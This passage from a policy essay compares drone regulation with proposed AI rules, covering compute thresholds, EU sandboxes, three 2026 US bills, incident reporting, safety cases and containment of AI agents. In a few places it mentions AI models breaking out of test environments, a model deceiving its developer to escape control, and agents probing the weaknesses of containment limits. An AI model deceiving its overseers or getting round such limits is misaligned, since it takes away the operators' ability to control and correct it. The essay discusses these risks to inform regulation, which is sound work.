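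David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. He argues that it would burden smaller developers and so help rich laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he estimates that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed limit. Anthropic's disclosure undermines that estimate, since some frontier models took less than ten times the limit. Sacks may still be right about the burden on smaller developers, which depends on what the threshold triggers. A start-up could manage one standard test far more easily than a full audit.

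The FAA's registration task force recommended its weight threshold for registration only and warned against using it to set operating limits. Compute is likewise a reasonable way to decide whose models a regulator should examine, but a poor way to judge which models are dangerous. The AI Act partly allows for this, because a provider can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

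Regulators could rely partly on a direct measurement, as they did with injury tests for drones flown over people. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers to put more effort into that stage, much as a weight limit leads a drone designer to leave out a sensor.

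### Waivers, sandboxes and approval before release

The AI Act requires each EU country to offer a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The company is not fined if it follows the plan in good faith, but it remains liable for damage. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned.

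The FAA's BEYOND test programme is the nearest drone equivalent to an AI sandbox, because both are trials, whereas a waiver allows ordinary business for years. BEYOND was meant to study flight without observers, but it used observers on nearly all its flights. AI sandboxes could have the same problem. If an employee checks every answer during the trial, the authority learns little about how the system will perform when the company sells it without that check. A useful trial has to remove a safeguard at some point, on a small scale and where a failure would do limited harm. The compulsory sandbox report is an improvement on drone waivers, because the FAA had no formal process for collecting lessons from them.

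*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US bills from late 2026 that would go beyond sandboxes and let the government stop a dangerous model. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the government could do | Nearest drone arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Set safety standards and block a release | FAA inspectors at Amazon's flight demonstrations |
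| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need | A waiver or type certificate |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards | Independent bodies that examine European class C1 to C3 drones |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the system that frustrated drone companies. The FAA refused most of the waiver requests it decided and gave applicants few examples of evidence it would accept. Once it had a standard package, approvals took only days. An AI regulator could avoid the worst of this by publishing approved applications, with trade secrets removed, from the first year.

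Standard packages have a drawback, though. Most police forces took the cheaper drone package and its single receiver. If AI developers were offered a ready-made set of tests, they would probably also design their systems to pass those tests, and would have less reason to look for dangers that the tests leave out.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see independent testers as a way to deal with the speed of AI development. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" and proposed competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. European drone rules show that outside bodies can do this job when they have something definite to measure, such as the energy transmitted to a dummy's head. For AI, the verifiers would often have to choose what to measure themselves, and a company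 could shop for the verifier with the easiest tests. Holding verifiers accountable for outcomes is therefore essential, but it is hard to do for disasters that have not happened yet.

The SAFE AI Act relies least on the companies. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The bill would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. If officials define that oversight as a number of people, the requirement may resemble the one for drone observers.

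Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The drone record suggests the delay could be even longer. The FAA missed both of Congress's deadlines for its rule on flight beyond line of sight, although it is an experienced regulator and had been working on the rule since 2021. The delay is less serious because the bill's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately.

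Approval also works differently for products that can be copied. The FAA could stop a company's night flights by revoking its waiver. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. That is an argument for requiring approval before downloadable models are released, though the drone record offers no way to test it.

A single approval also doesn't cover later changes. The MK30 already had FAA approval when a software update caused the motors on two of the drones to shut off. Companies change AI models frequently too, so incident reports matter as much as the first test. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) credits part of airline safety to anonymous reports that don't expose the person to punishment, which analysts search for the causes of future accidents.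 Reports of near misses are especially useful because near misses are far more common than crashes. FPF notes that an earlier federal draft, unlike the state laws, counted incidents in which nobody was harmed, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control.

### Safety targets and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers have begun to write them for their models. In some, they argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and in others that safeguards would stop it from causing one. Europe's drone risk assessment, SORA, is a standardised safety case that uses numbers, which raises the question of whether AI could have the same.

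SORA's numbers are useful because engineers can use them to work out how well a drone's avoidance system must perform. Suppose that a drone without avoidance would have a near mid-air collision once in 1,000 flight hours, and that one in 1,000 of those would become a real collision. That gives one collision per million hours. The target in uncontrolled airspace is fewer than one per 10 million, so the avoidance system has to prevent 90% of the near mid-air collisions. If the drone's camera spots the other aircraft too late in 5% of encounters, the manoeuvre can fail in only about 5% of the rest. The accident rate that the public tolerates therefore sets a performance requirement for a neural network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) deals with the link between a model's performance and the safety of nearby aircraft.

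Every step needs a number that somebody can measure or simulate. Researchers can use radar records of how aircraft fly to simulate millions of encounters, but they have no such records of how people might misuse a general-purpose model to build a weapon. A developer can measure how often the model refuses a dangerous request, but not how many people will make one, how many of them could act on the answer, or how many would have succeeded without it.

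Even in aviation, complete evidence quickly becomes hard to gather. EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in the conditions for which a learned system is intended, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). One method divides each condition, such as distance, height or speed, into ranges and checks every combination. With ten ranges each, six conditions make a million combinations and twelve make a trillion. Collision avoidance is manageable because a handful of conditions describes most of an encounter, but nobody can list all the conditions for a model that answers any question in any language.

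The harm a drone can do also has physical limits. Its mass and speed cap the energy of a crash, and a runaway drone can travel only as far as its battery allows. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, and the same trigger may affect many copies on the same day. The harm can also occur far from the person who caused it. A target of one death per million flight hours transfers badly to AI because there is no natural equivalent of a flight hour, and because an average can hide a small chance of an enormous loss.

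AI has one advantage over drones in testing, because a developer can run a model millions of times instead of waiting for aircraft to log flight hours. By the same arithmetic used for flight hours, three million trials without a failure support a claim of less than one failure per million uses, but only if real use resembles the test and somebody recognises every failure. People who want to misuse a model search for requests that testers missed, whereas glider pilots don't try to stay in the blind spots of a drone's camera.

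The comparison with drones works much better for AI built for a narrow task. A program that reads one type of X-ray has a definite set of inputs, each with a correct answer, and a hospital can measure how often it misses tumours. A regulator could set a target for that rate and leave the method to the manufacturer, as SORA does.

Containment may work even for general AI models. Under SORA, an engineer can rely on a small independent device that ends the flight at a boundary, instead of proving that the whole navigation program is correct. The operator of an AI agent can create a similar boundary by limiting which computers the agent can reach, which passwords it holds and how much money it can spend. A separate, much simpler program can enforce those limits. The operator would still need evidence that the agent can't get around them. That evidence would be harder to collect than for a drone,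 because an agent, unlike a drone, might look for weaknesses in the limits.
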